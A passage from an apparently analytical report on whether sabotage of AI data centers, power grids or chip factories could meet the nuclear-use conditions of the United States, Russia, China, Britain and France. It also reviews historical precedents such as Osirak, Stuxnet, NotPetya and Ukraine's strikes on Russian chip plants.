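Whether the doctrines allow a nuclear response also depends on who attacks. Both reviews include a promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none and that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would protect most states that might carry out such an attack. The promise does not cover Russia or China. It may not cover Iran either, because the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025.

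### Russia

Russia lists its conditions for using nuclear weapons in a decree, *Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence*. President Putin issued one version in June 2020 and a revised one in November 2024.

| 2020 | November 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Conventional aggression that threatens the very existence of the state | Conventional aggression against Russia or Belarus that critically threatens sovereignty or territorial integrity |
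| Reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies | The same, plus reliable data on a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons that cross Russia's border |
| Use of nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia or its allies | The same, plus their use against Russian forces or facilities abroad |
| Action against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation | The same in substance |

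The condition about critical sites comes closest to covering sabotage. The official English version of the 2020 text says "attack", but the Russian word, *vozdeistvie*, means any action that affects a site, so it could include a cyberattack. Whether a site qualifies depends on what it does. A data center that processed missile warnings would qualify if Russia could not retaliate without it, but one that runs a search engine would not. A substation supplying a command post might also qualify, although command posts have their own generators, so losing the public grid should not disable them. A chip factory seems very unlikely to qualify, since its loss would affect nuclear forces only years later.

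The 2024 condition about drones and missiles differs in that it applies regardless of the target. A mass drone raid aimed only at data centers would meet it, but a cyberattack would not, even if it disabled every data center in Russia. On a literal reading, Ukraine has met this condition many times, since it has sent hundreds of drones across the border in a single night.

Russia has often changed its conditions for using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Russia's Military Doctrine* describes how the 2000 doctrine appeared to lower the threshold set in 1997, which was a threat to the country's existence. The 2010 doctrine restored that threshold, and the 2024 revision dropped it again.

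Ukraine has also come close to testing the condition about critical sites. In May 2024 its drones hit radar stations at Armavir and Orsk that detect nuclear missiles. In June 2025 it launched drones from trucks inside Russia and destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia could have argued that either attack weakened its ability to retaliate, but it answered both with conventional weapons, as it did Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and these attacks left most of Russia's forces intact, so they cannot show how Russia would treat a similar attack by the United States.

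### Medvedev's article

On November 23, 2026, Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, published an article about these conditions in the *Moscow Journal of International Law*. Its title translates as "State Sovereignty and Nuclear Weapons: International Legal Aspects of Ensuring National Security". Medvedev argues that in some circumstances Russia's president has both a right and a duty to use nuclear weapons.

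The legal argument rests on a 1996 advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. In excerpts published in Kommersant's *«Это должны в полной мере осознать все, кто сегодня играет с огнем»* (2026), Medvedev quotes the court's statement that it could not decide whether nuclear use would be lawful in extreme self-defense, when a state's survival is at stake. He concludes that international law does not forbid it, and dismisses the court's uncertainty as unimportant because no rule expressly bans such use. This overstates the opinion, because the court left the question open and also found that nuclear use would generally violate the laws of war. Even on Medvedev's reading, the argument covers only a threat to the state's survival.

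Medvedev also reads the Russian decree too broadly. According to *Медведев назвал условие для упреждающего ядерного удара* (Rutkovskaya, 2026), he writes that a massed non-nuclear attack from air and space could justify a preemptive nuclear strike if it might cause technological, environmental or social catastrophes. The decree mentions such catastrophes only in connection with environmentally hazardous sites, and it lists them among the dangers that nuclear deterrence should counter, not among the conditions for nuclear use. A nuclear power station is plainly a hazardous site, and a chip factory might be one because it stores toxic gases, but a data center is not in any ordinary sense.

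Open Magazine's *Dmitry Medvedev Says Ukraine, NATO Actions Have Prompted Russia to Consider Nuclear* (2026) quotes Medvedev, a senior Russian official, through the Russian state news agency TASS. He writes that Ukraine and NATO countries have "formally" already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike, but that Russia has so far seen no direct need to use nuclear weapons. He adds that the president always weighs the "proportionality between the actual damage inflicted and the retaliatory measures". Medvedev therefore believes that the conditions for nuclear use have been met, but that meeting them did not by itself decide whether Russia would use nuclear weapons.

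*Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (Skuratov, 2026) summarizes a daily report on the war by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group. ISW sees the article as part of a Kremlin effort to make Western governments restrain Ukraine's drone and missile strikes. It also judges that years of intense strikes inside Russia have not raised the real likelihood of nuclear use. Medvedev's record supports a skeptical reading. In a 2024 interview, he claimed a "moral and legal right" to respond to damage to Russia's security, as Charter97's *Medvedev Justifies Nuclear Strike With Laws Of Ancient Babylon* reported. The decree also leaves the decision on nuclear use to the president alone.

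The article appeared four days after Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen. Their declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It makes no promise about first use and does not mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three set no timetable for the dialogue, and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. If the dialogue happens, it would still be a natural place to discuss attacks on data centers.

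### China's promise and its possible exceptions

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. It repeated the promise in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. That wording rules out a Chinese nuclear response to any cyberattack or conventional strike on a data center, a grid or a chip factory, however many people the attack killed.

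Foreign governments doubt that China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first would hold in a desperate war. In 2005 Zhu Chenghu, a Chinese major general, told foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States attacked targets on Chinese territory with conventional ones. China's foreign ministry called this his personal opinion. *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 textbook for officers of China's missile force, discusses lowering the threshold for nuclear threats if a stronger enemy threatens conventional attacks on targets such as nuclear power stations, hydroelectric dams or major cities. Scholars disagree about whether the passage refers to actual nuclear use or only to a bluff to stop the attacks.

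The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military is more pessimistic, judging that China would probably consider a nuclear strike if a non-nuclear attack threatened its nuclear forces or their command systems, or had strategic effects close to those of a nuclear strike. If that is right, China's unwritten exceptions look much like America's written ones and could cover a collapse of the national grid. But the Pentagon is guessing at a rival's intentions and has an institutional interest in assuming the worst. There is very little evidence that these exceptions would cover an attack on an ordinary AI data center.

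### Britain, France and NATO

Britain would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence", including the defense of its NATO allies. It is openly ambiguous about when, how and at what scale it would use them. In its 2021 defense review, Britain promises not to use them against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reserves the right to reconsider if "emerging technologies" threaten an impact comparable to that of chemical or biological weapons. A cyberweapon that could cause a deadly national blackout might meet that standard, but the theft of a model or the loss of a training run would not.

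France's nuclear deterrent protects its "vital interests", which each president defines and none has defined fully. In 2006 President Jacques Chirac put territory, population and sovereignty at their core, and said that strategic supplies could also be among them. The remark was vague, but it is the best support in any Western nuclear policy for covering a chip factory, possibly even one in another country. French policy also allows for a single nuclear warning strike to restore deterrence, which gives the president an option short of all-out nuclear war. However, President Emmanuel Macron said in October 2022 that a Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine would not directly affect France's fundamental interests, which suggests that the destruction of a data center is very unlikely to qualify.

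NATO decided in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, and that the allies would judge each case individually. In 2021 they added that several cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. The alliance has invoked Article 5 only once, after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. Albania considered asking the allies to invoke it in 2022, after Iranian hackers disrupted its government services, but broke off diplomatic relations with Iran instead.

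NATO's Article 5 obliges each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", but it is not in itself a nuclear threat. An ally could respond to an attack on a data center by sending engineers. The treaty applies mainly to attacks in Europe and North America, which leaves out data centers in the Gulf and chip factories in Taiwan. NATO's 2022 strategy calls the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons "extremely remote".

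Russian commentators want the allies to doubt even the promise of conventional defense. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 23, 2026* (2026), available from Critical Threats, describes an article in the state outlet Gazeta.ru by Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired Russian colonel. He asked whether the United States would respond at all to an attack on Estonia or Finland. An ally that hesitated to respond to an invasion would be very unlikely to risk nuclear war over a data center.

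### Three routes to a nuclear response

The table gives the reading most favorable to a government that wants to treat the attack as a nuclear matter.

| | AI data center | Grid that feeds it | Chip factory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Only with national effects, or if nuclear command depends on it | The best fit, if the blackout is long and deadly | Weak, because the harm is mostly economic |
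| Russia | If nuclear retaliation depends on it, or if massed drones or missiles cross the border to reach it | The same, or if conventional attacks critically threaten sovereignty | Only if massed weapons cross the border, or as part of a wider war |
| China | No | Not officially | No |
| Britain | Very doubtful | Possible in an extreme case | Very doubtful |
| France | Very doubtful | Possible in an extreme case | Arguable as a strategic supply |

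A state could support these readings by arguing that the attack caused mass harm to civilians, damaged nuclear command or warning systems, or threatened the state's survival.

The argument from mass harm applies mainly to attacks on the grid. A blackout in freezing weather killed 246 people in Texas in February 2021, by the state's official count. If a foreign government had caused it, many countries would probably have called it an armed attack, but a nuclear reply would have killed far more people than the blackout did. A strike confined to an AI campus would kill fewer people than the Texas blackout, unless hospitals or emergency services relied on the campus's computers, and it might leave more electricity for other users nearby. The argument will get stronger as essential services come to depend on AI and lose the staff who could run them without it.

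The argument about nuclear command is narrower and more plausible. It appears in the 2018 American review, the Russian decree and the Pentagon's reading of Chinese strategy. The reasoning is that an attacker who disables a country's warning systems may be about to launch a nuclear strike, so the victim may not dare wait. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement does not stop armed forces from using AI to sort the radar and satellite data that the decision depends on. If they did this work in a commercial data center, an attack meant for a company could disable part of a warning system. Military officials call such sharing "entanglement". Telling rivals which buildings to avoid would reduce the danger, but it has the same drawback as a public list of critical sites.

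It is hardest to argue that an attack on any single building threatens the state's survival. Even losing every advanced chip factory in Taiwan would severely damage the world economy but would not immediately bring down any government. The argument works only if leaders share the fear behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and believe that losing their own leading AI project would end their country's independence. None of the published policies includes this view.

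### AI that could disarm a nuclear power

Part of the case for MAIM is that advanced AI might let its owner escape nuclear deterrence. Today a country can retaliate after a surprise attack because submarines hide, mobile launchers keep moving, and no missile defense can stop a large salvo. AI might weaken all of these protections by finding submarines in sonar data, spotting launchers in satellite images, guiding interceptors, or breaking into command networks. A country that could do this well enough might strike first, or threaten to, without fearing retaliation. On this argument, a data center training such an AI matters to nuclear strategy even if it has no connection to any weapon. Both its owner, who wants to protect it, and its rivals, who want to stop it, therefore have a reason to make nuclear threats.

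A disarming strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 200 mobile launchers and an enemy's AI gives it a 98% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average four launchers survive, and their missiles could destroy several cities. The chance that none survives is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 1.8%. To have even a 50% chance of destroying all of them, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.65% per launcher. These odds assume that the launchers are destroyed independently. An AI that disabled the command network could put all 200 out of action at once, so a defender has more to fear from that than from better satellite images.

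The defender would also respond, with decoys, quieter submarines and backup communications. An AI that designed a perfect interceptor would still need factories to build thousands of them, and rival satellites could see that happening. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner of the AI race would completely dominate the losers, but a state that mistakenly expected such domination could still start a preventive war.

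A nuclear threat to stop such a project would still be hard to believe, mainly because of timing. While the AI is unfinished, both sides' nuclear forces still work, so a rival that used nuclear weapons would invite its own destruction to prevent something that might never happen. Once the AI can disarm the rival, the threat comes too late. The threat makes sense only in a short period when the rival is convinced it is about to lose its deterrent, and people outside the project may not know when that period has begun. A threat by the owner to answer sabotage with nuclear weapons would also be hard to believe, because the owner would be risking its cities for a model it could train again.

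The history of missile defense supports these doubts. Like the AI that rivals fear, a good missile shield would let its owner attack without suffering full retaliation. In a joint statement of May 2026, reported by GDN Online, Xi and Putin said that Trump's planned Golden Dome shield threatened global strategic stability. The Soviet Union objected in similar terms to President Reagan's missile defense plan in the 1980s, but it looked for ways to get its missiles past the defense rather than bombing the laboratories. Russia's decree lists missile defenses, hypersonic weapons and attack drones among the dangers that its nuclear forces should deter, but it does not list AI. None of the five countries' policies makes a rival's research a condition for nuclear use.

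A state can use nuclear weapons to frighten a rival without threatening certain war. Schelling described threats that "leave something to chance", in which a government deliberately raises the risk that a crisis will escalate beyond its control. A country worried about its rival's AI could put more submarines to sea, keep missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, or let lower-ranking officers fire them if they lose contact with the capital. These steps are more believable than a promise to start a nuclear war over a data center, but they would also leave less time to find out whether a warning system failed because of enemy action or a cooling fault.

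## How states have labeled past sabotage of power grids, nuclear plants and chip factories

No government has published how it would classify a peacetime attack that wrecked a data center, but many have had to classify attacks on similar facilities. Nuclear plants resemble AI data centers in that an attacker may strike because of what the owner could do in a few years rather than what the owner can do now. Power grids and chip factories are part of AI infrastructure, or close to it. The victims of past attacks often used strong language but took little visible action.

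### Nuclear plants

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel announced it the next day and claimed self-defense, arguing that Iraq would have used the reactor to make atomic bombs. Iraq called the raid a grave act of aggression and complained to the UN Security Council.

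UN Security Council *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned Israel's "military attack" on Iraq as a "clear violation of the Charter" and quoted the ban on force in Article 2(4). It passed 15 to 0, with the United States in favor, after negotiators left out the sanctions that Iraq wanted. The General Assembly, which cannot impose sanctions, later used a stronger label. Its *Resolution 36/27* condemned an "act of aggression" and warned Israel against more "armed attacks against nuclear facilities".

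Iraq did not strike back. It was already at war with Iran and could hardly fight another enemy. Instead it put more effort into a secret program to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned how large the program was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Israel was quieter about its attack on Syria. Shortly after midnight on September 6, 2007, eight Israeli jets dropped 17 tons of explosives on a building in the Syrian desert that Israeli intelligence had identified as a nuclear reactor. The strike killed at least ten workers, and perhaps as many as three dozen, according to *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012). Israeli planners had chosen a narrow air raid over a wider one, and the government did not claim credit. Psychologists who had studied President Bashar al-Assad for years thought he might not retaliate if Israel left him a "zone of denial". Assad could not admit the loss without also admitting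 that he had hidden a reactor from international inspectors.

Syria did not retaliate for Israel's 2007 air raid. It accused Israel of aggression but left out the facts that would have made inaction embarrassing. In the Syrian Arab Republic's *Identical letters dated 9 September 2007*, Syria's ambassador told the UN that Israeli aircraft had breached Syrian airspace and dropped munitions "without managing to cause any human casualties or material damage", but he still called the raid "blatant aggression". UN News' *Syrian Foreign Minister says Security Council should condemn Israeli acts* (2007) reports that the foreign minister asked the Council to condemn it. About three weeks after the raid, Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building.

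CIA director Michael Hayden relied on analysts who believed that Assad would start an all-out war if American bombers destroyed the reactor. Hayden later said that the analysts had been wrong, according to Ynetnews, but they had been judging an American attack, which never happened. When Israel finally confirmed in 2018 that it had carried out the raid, its military chief, Gadi Eisenkot, said that everyone involved had known it could start a war, as PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* reports.

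Iran had even more freedom in how it described Stuxnet. The software probably ruined about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, while hiding the cause from their operators, before a Belarusian security company found it in June 2010. Iranian officials first said it had infected some staff computers at another nuclear site without doing serious harm. In November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted enemies had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. In April 2011, an Iranian general, Gholamreza Jalali, blamed the United States and Israel. Neither government has officially acknowledged the operation, although The New York Times reported in 2012 that they had developed the software together.

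Iran never claimed a right of self-defense over Stuxnet, though the first edition of the Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, records that some of its experts thought Stuxnet had reached the level of an armed attack. Iran may have retaliated in secret. In 2012 hackers wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and others disrupted the websites of American banks. American officials blamed Iran for both. But Western governments were also tightening sanctions on Iranian oil and banks at the time, so Stuxnet was not the only possible motive.

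Iran responded much more publicly to sabotage in 2021. On April 11 an explosion cut power to the centrifuges at Natanz. Nobody died, and again no government officially claimed responsibility. Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, called it "nuclear terrorism" the same day, and the foreign minister blamed Israel the next. Within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, the highest level it had ever reached. Israeli officials also blamed Iran for attacking an Israeli-owned cargo ship two days after the explosion.

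The 2021 explosion at Natanz is probably the closest precedent for an attack on the power supply of an AI campus. Iran responded mainly by pushing ahead with the enrichment that the attacker wanted to stop. A government that lost a training run to sabotage could respond the same way, by giving the developer more money and chips or by dropping safety checks that slowed it down. Hendrycks and his co-authors want sabotage to persuade states to slow down, but the sabotage at Natanz had the opposite effect, at least in the short term.

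### Power grids and government networks

On December 23, 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours. It was the first publicly known blackout caused by a cyberattack. Ukraine's security service blamed Russian intelligence within days. American specialists who helped investigate published a technical account but named no culprit. A second attack, in December 2016, cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. Less than two weeks later, President Petro Poroshenko accused Russia of waging a "cyberwar".

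Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the east since 2014, so a more serious label for the blackouts would have given it few new options. It investigated and adopted a national cybersecurity strategy, but launched no separate military operation in response. In October 2020, nearly five years after the first blackout, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both blackouts. A victim that waited that long for its allies to agree on who was responsible would struggle to argue that force was still necessary to stop the attack.

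The same six officers faced charges over NotPetya, destructive software disguised as ransomware. It spread from a Ukrainian accounting program on June 27, 2017, and disabled computers at companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk. The usual estimate of the damage is $10 billion. Ukraine blamed Russia within four days. Britain and the United States took nearly eight months, and the White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". The US Treasury imposed sanctions the following month. Britain accused Russia of disregarding Ukrainian sovereignty, although it does not treat sovereignty as a rule of international law in itself.

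Neither government called NotPetya an armed attack, but some insurers treated it as close to war. Zurich refused to pay the food company Mondelez, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". The drugmaker Merck sued its insurers over about $1.4 billion in losses, and judges in New Jersey ruled that a similar exclusion did not apply. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks from cyber policies. The owner of a sabotaged data center could therefore lose its cover if its own government blamed a foreign state, which would give the owner a reason to lobby for a milder label.

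Albania's response to a cyberattack that killed nobody was the sharpest on this list. The country hosts members of an exiled Iranian opposition group, and on July 15, 2022, hackers attacked its government's networks. Less than eight weeks later, the government called the attack "State-sponsored aggression" by Iran, cut diplomatic relations and gave the Iranian embassy's staff 24 hours to leave. No country was previously known to have cut diplomatic relations over a cyberattack, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Albania Cuts Diplomatic Ties with Iran over July Cyberattack*.

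Albania's government described its response as both "extreme" and "fully proportionate". It also said that the damage was minimal, that every system was working again and that the hackers had not permanently erased any data. The White House, however, said the attack had "destroyed government data" (Watson, 2022, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran's Cyberattack against Albania*). Albanian officials wanted to reassure their citizens and to justify a drastic step, so they called the damage small and the threat grave. Outsiders judging a response by the harm done may not be able to trust the victim's account of that harm.

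Prime Minister Edi Rama disclosed a month later that Albania had also considered invoking Article 5 (Politico, *Albania weighed invoking NATO's Article 5 over Iranian cyberattack*, 2022). So a government can seriously consider the gravest label and reject it without outsiders knowing. The United States sent experts to help and imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Another cyberattack disrupted Albanian border systems within days of Albania breaking off relations, and NPR (2022) described the confrontation as "heating up".

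### Russian chip factories

Ukraine's attacks on Russian chip factories have been open, repeated and part of a full-scale war. The most frequent target is Kremniy El in the city of Bryansk, which makes components for missiles, radars and aircraft. RBC-Ukraine's *Kremniy El plant ceases operations in Russia* (2024) lists drone attacks in August and September 2023, June 2024 and October 2024. The October 2024 attack stopped production, and the plant had trouble buying spare parts for its equipment and power supply. The plant told the state news agency TASS that six drones damaged its production lines and a warehouse on January 24, 2025, stopping work again but injuring nobody, according to The Moscow Times' *Major Russian Microchip Factory Halts Production After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025). RBC-Ukraine's *Drones strike Bryansk's Kremniy El plant* (2025) reports another drone attack that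 April.

On March 10, 2026, Ukraine struck a microchip plant in the Russian city of Bryansk with British-made Storm Shadow cruise missiles. The Ukrainian defense ministry called the plant "a key supplier of microchips for Russian precision weapons", and President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly congratulated the armed forces, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Six killed and 42 injured in Ukrainian missile strike on Russian city* (2026) reports. Ukraine's General Staff said the missiles had hit the main production building and a store of components, and judged that the plant was no longer working. RBC-Ukraine's *Strike on Bryansk plant could halt Iskander chip supply for six months* (2026) estimates that the strike could cut off chips for Iskander missiles for that long.

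Russia's foreign ministry called the strike a "terrorist attack" and said that Britain had overstepped international law (Reuters, *Russia accuses Ukraine, Britain of 'terrorist attack' on border city*, 2026). It also warned of "a fundamentally new level of destruction and human casualties" (Zadorozhnyy, *Russia blames UK for Storm Shadow strike on military plant*, 2026). In a speech eight days after the strike, Iulia Zhdanova, Russia's arms control envoy in Vienna, put the toll at eight dead and 55 injured. She described an attack on "the civilian population" of Bryansk and never mentioned the chip plant (OSCE, *Statement by Ms. Iulia Zhdanova*, 2026). By leaving it out, Russia avoided arguing about whether a supplier of missile parts was a lawful target.

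Russia opened a terrorism case and answered Ukraine with a barrage of missiles and drones, which Zhdanova said had hit arms factories, energy sites and airfields. Russia also claimed that British and French specialists must have helped plan the strike, but it only summoned the two countries' ambassadors "to lodge a strong protest", according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Summons British and French Ambassadors Over Deadly Ukrainian Attack on Bryansk* (2026). Russia did not attack either country, even though it had publicly accused two other nuclear powers of direct involvement in destroying a chip factory and killing eight of its people. The three governments had been arguing for years over how far Western help to Ukraine could go, which may have made this episode less dangerous than a sudden attack would be.

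Ukraine then struck a semiconductor factory in Voronezh with cruise missiles on June 22, killing at least five people, although most of the workers had reached a shelter. Ukraine's military said that Russia used the factory's products in precision weapons fired at Ukrainian territory, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Electronics Plant in Voronezh, Killing At Least 5* (2026). Ukraine attacked Kremniy El again on July 7, and its General Staff said the aim was to reduce Russia's "military-economic potential", according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026).

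On October 23 missiles hit the Proton plant in Oryol, which grows its own crystals and turns them into finished chips. Its customers include the defense ministry, the gas company Gazprom and the nuclear company Rosatom. The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026) reports that it also makes parts for systems connected to nuclear weapons. Three days later Ukraine's military said it had confirmed that the chip workshop was destroyed, according to 24 Kanal (2026). NV's *Fire breaks out at Russian electronics plant in Oryol after missile attack* (2026) reports that missiles started another fire at the plant on November 7. Russia still did not respond with nuclear weapons, which fits the view that losing a supplier of parts is too remote from its nuclear forces to count.

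None of these factories makes AI chips. The Kyiv Independent compares Kremniy El's manufacturing to the world standard of the mid-1990s, which is good enough to guide a missile. Ukraine can defend its strikes by pointing to the weapons that contain the parts. Bombing a factory that makes the most advanced chips would be harder to justify, because such a factory also supplies civilian customers around the world.

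### Threats to destroy Taiwan's factories

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has not suffered such an attack, but Americans have publicly discussed destroying its factories for years to keep them from China. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, brought the idea wide attention. It proposed deterring an invasion by making the island not worth taking, without threatening a war between great powers. As the Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC* summarizes the plan, Taiwan would threaten to wreck TSMC's plants itself, target chip plants in China and prepare for a long insurgency. An invasion would automatically trigger TSMC's destruction, so Chinese leaders could not hope to talk Taiwan out of it.

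The threat can deter an invasion only if China wants the factories. In 2020 Chinese plants made only 6% of the chips that China used, so losing access to TSMC would have hurt. China's Taiwan Affairs Office replied that the country's pursuit of unification was "definitely not for TSMC", but China would have reason to say this even if it were false.

Critics in the United States thought the plan would backfire. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argued that destroying TSMC would weaken Taiwan's defenders, whose own missiles need advanced chips, and that cutting off China's chip supply would achieve the same aim more safely. The US Army War College's follow-up discussion, *Broken Nest China and Taiwan Part 2*, mentions that another critic, Eric Chan, disagreed with McKinney and Harris on many points.

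Current and former American officials then raised the possibility that the United States, rather than Taiwan, might destroy the factories. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, said that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. Many people took this as a threat to bomb them. O'Brien clarified three times that only China would destroy TSMC, according to the Taiwanese outlet i-Media (2026). Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025, had repeatedly argued for disabling or destroying the plants if China invaded. In 2023 Congressman Seth Moulton mentioned a threat to blow up TSMC as one idea for deterring China, but he later stressed that he was not recommending it.

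Chiu Kuo-cheng, then Taiwan's defense minister, replied to Moulton that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up the island's facilities. Other Taiwanese officials and experts argued that destroying the factories would be unnecessary, because they would soon stop without foreign materials and steady power, and China could not run them. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, told *60 Minutes* that war would destroy the company along with everything else. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch maker of TSMC's most advanced machines, could disable them remotely, which would have much the same effect as bombing the factories.

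In August 2026 Hupan Kanju, a social media account with links to Beijing, responded to American talk of destroying TSMC's factories by presenting China as the side that would look after them. i-Media reports that the account proposed guaranteeing TSMC's independent management after unification, giving the company access to the mainland's market and sharing the benefits with smaller Taiwanese businesses.

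Governments would label the destruction of TSMC mainly according to who did it and whether Taiwan agreed. If Taiwan wrecked its own plants, it would not be attacking anyone. If American forces did it at Taiwan's request, most lawyers would see a defender destroying property to deny it to an invader. Without that request, the United States would be using force against the people it claimed to protect, and Chiu's reply suggests Taiwan would see it that way. China would probably call any of these acts sabotage of Chinese property, since it regards Taiwan as its own territory. Bombing chip plants on the mainland, as part of the Broken Nest plan, would be far more dangerous than anything done to TSMC.

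### Whether deniability and deaths explain the labels

A victim state seems likely to choose a mild label if the attacker can deny the act and nobody dies, because the public has no deaths to react to and the government can wait for evidence. The table compares this expectation with nine incidents.

| Case | Damage | Time to attribution | Victim's label | Victim's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
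| Osirak, 1981 | Loss of a reactor, 11 deaths | One day, by Israel's admission | Act of aggression | Complaint to the UN, secret uranium program |
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | Loss of a reactor, 10 to 36 deaths | Same day by Syria; over ten years for Israel's admission | Airspace breach and aggression, with no damage | Complaint to the UN |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | About ten months after discovery | Interference by enemies | Nothing in public, perhaps cyberattacks |
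| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Blackout of up to six hours | Days by Ukraine; nearly five years for US charges | Russian cyberattack | Investigation, new cyber strategy |
| Ukraine's grid, 2016 | Blackout of about an hour | Under two weeks by Ukraine; nearly four years for US charges | Cyberwar | Investigation, better defenses |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Four days by Ukraine; nearly eight months by Britain and the US | Destructive and costly cyberattack | Sanctions, later criminal charges |
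| Natanz power supply, 2021 | Loss of power and centrifuges | One day | Nuclear terrorism | 60% enrichment, perhaps an attack on a ship |
| Albania, 2022 | Disruption of government services | Under eight weeks | State-sponsored aggression | End of diplomatic relations |
| Kremniy El, March 2026 | Heavy damage to a factory, eight deaths | Same day, by Ukraine's admission | Terrorist attack | Protest to Britain and France, strikes on Ukraine |

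The labels fit the expectation poorly. Iran's mild words about Stuxnet match it, but its 2021 accusation of nuclear terrorism and Albania's talk of aggression do not. Albania used the same word for a few weeks of trouble with government computers that Iraq had used for the bombing of a reactor, though the two acts were very different under the scale and effects test in international law. Calling an attack "aggression" commits a government to almost nothing, so the word is weak evidence of how grave the government thinks the attack was.

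The victims' responses fit somewhat better. In six of the nine incidents (Stuxnet, both Ukrainian blackouts, NotPetya, the 2021 explosion at Natanz and the attack on Albania), the attacker could deny involvement and nobody is known to have died. None of those victims openly used force in reply. But Iraq and Syria did not use force either, although the air raids on them killed people and Israel had admitted the raid on Iraq. Only Russia openly used force, and it was already at war with its attacker. Whether the victim could risk fighting seems to explain the responses at least as well as deniability or deaths do.

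Russia's reactions to the attacks on Kremniy El come closest to a controlled comparison, since the factory and the attacker stayed the same. In January 2025 the plant reported its damage plainly, and Russia did not confront foreign governments as it did in March 2026, when eight people died. This supports the idea that deaths affect how a state reacts. But the weapon also changed, from Ukrainian drones to British missiles, and in 2026 Russia accused London of trying to disrupt peace talks due the following week. The deaths, the British missiles or the timing could each explain the harsher reaction.

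Syria's behavior in 2007 suggests that a government's decision about how to respond can also influence how it describes an attack. Assad apparently decided not to fight and then described the raid as harmless. If other governments do the same, the milder descriptions in the record are partly a result of restraint, so they can't be used to predict it.

Even the finding about force is weak, because it rests on only six cases. If victims of such sabotage had a 39% chance of openly responding with force, the chance of seeing no such response in six independent cases would still be (1 − 0.39)⁶, or about 5%. The record is therefore compatible with a chance of force as high as that. The cases also aren't independent, since three involve Russia and Ukraine and two involve Iran and its usual opponents. Counting each pair of opponents only once leaves three cases and raises the upper limit to about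 63%.

In the worked example about MAIM, covert sabotage was worthwhile only if the attacker thought it had less than a 6% chance of being treated as an armed attacker. To show with the same confidence, from history alone, that the chance of open force was that low, an attacker would need about 49 independent cases of sabotage, none of which met a forcible response. There may never be that many cases.

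The public record also leaves out whatever victims did in secret. If the cyberattacks of 2012 and the attack on the cargo ship in 2021 were Iran's replies, then Iran responded to both acts of sabotage at Natanz more forcefully than its public statements suggest. Other victims may have retaliated without anyone noticing. The record also omits sabotage that victims never discovered or never disclosed, and most cases of prepositioning.

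Most of the victims were also weaker than their attackers. Iran could not hope to win a war against the United States, and Albania could not hope to win one against Iran without help from its allies. The main exception is NotPetya, which cost companies in the United States and Britain, both nuclear-armed, a great deal of money and brought sanctions in return. It is the best evidence in the record that a strong state will tolerate a costly cyberattack, but the software was aimed mainly at Ukraine, and the American and British losses may have been accidental. A government that believed a rival had deliberately wrecked its leading AI project would have less reason to be patient.

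No nuclear power is publicly known to have sabotaged another's AI project. The Cold War offers no direct precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union never bombed each other's reactors or weapons laboratories. The closest episode is Russia's dispute with Britain and France over Bryansk, where Ukraine fired missiles that the two countries had supplied. If China fired missiles at an American chip plant, or the United States at a Chinese one, there would be no third country to retaliate against.

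## The strikes on data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia in 2026

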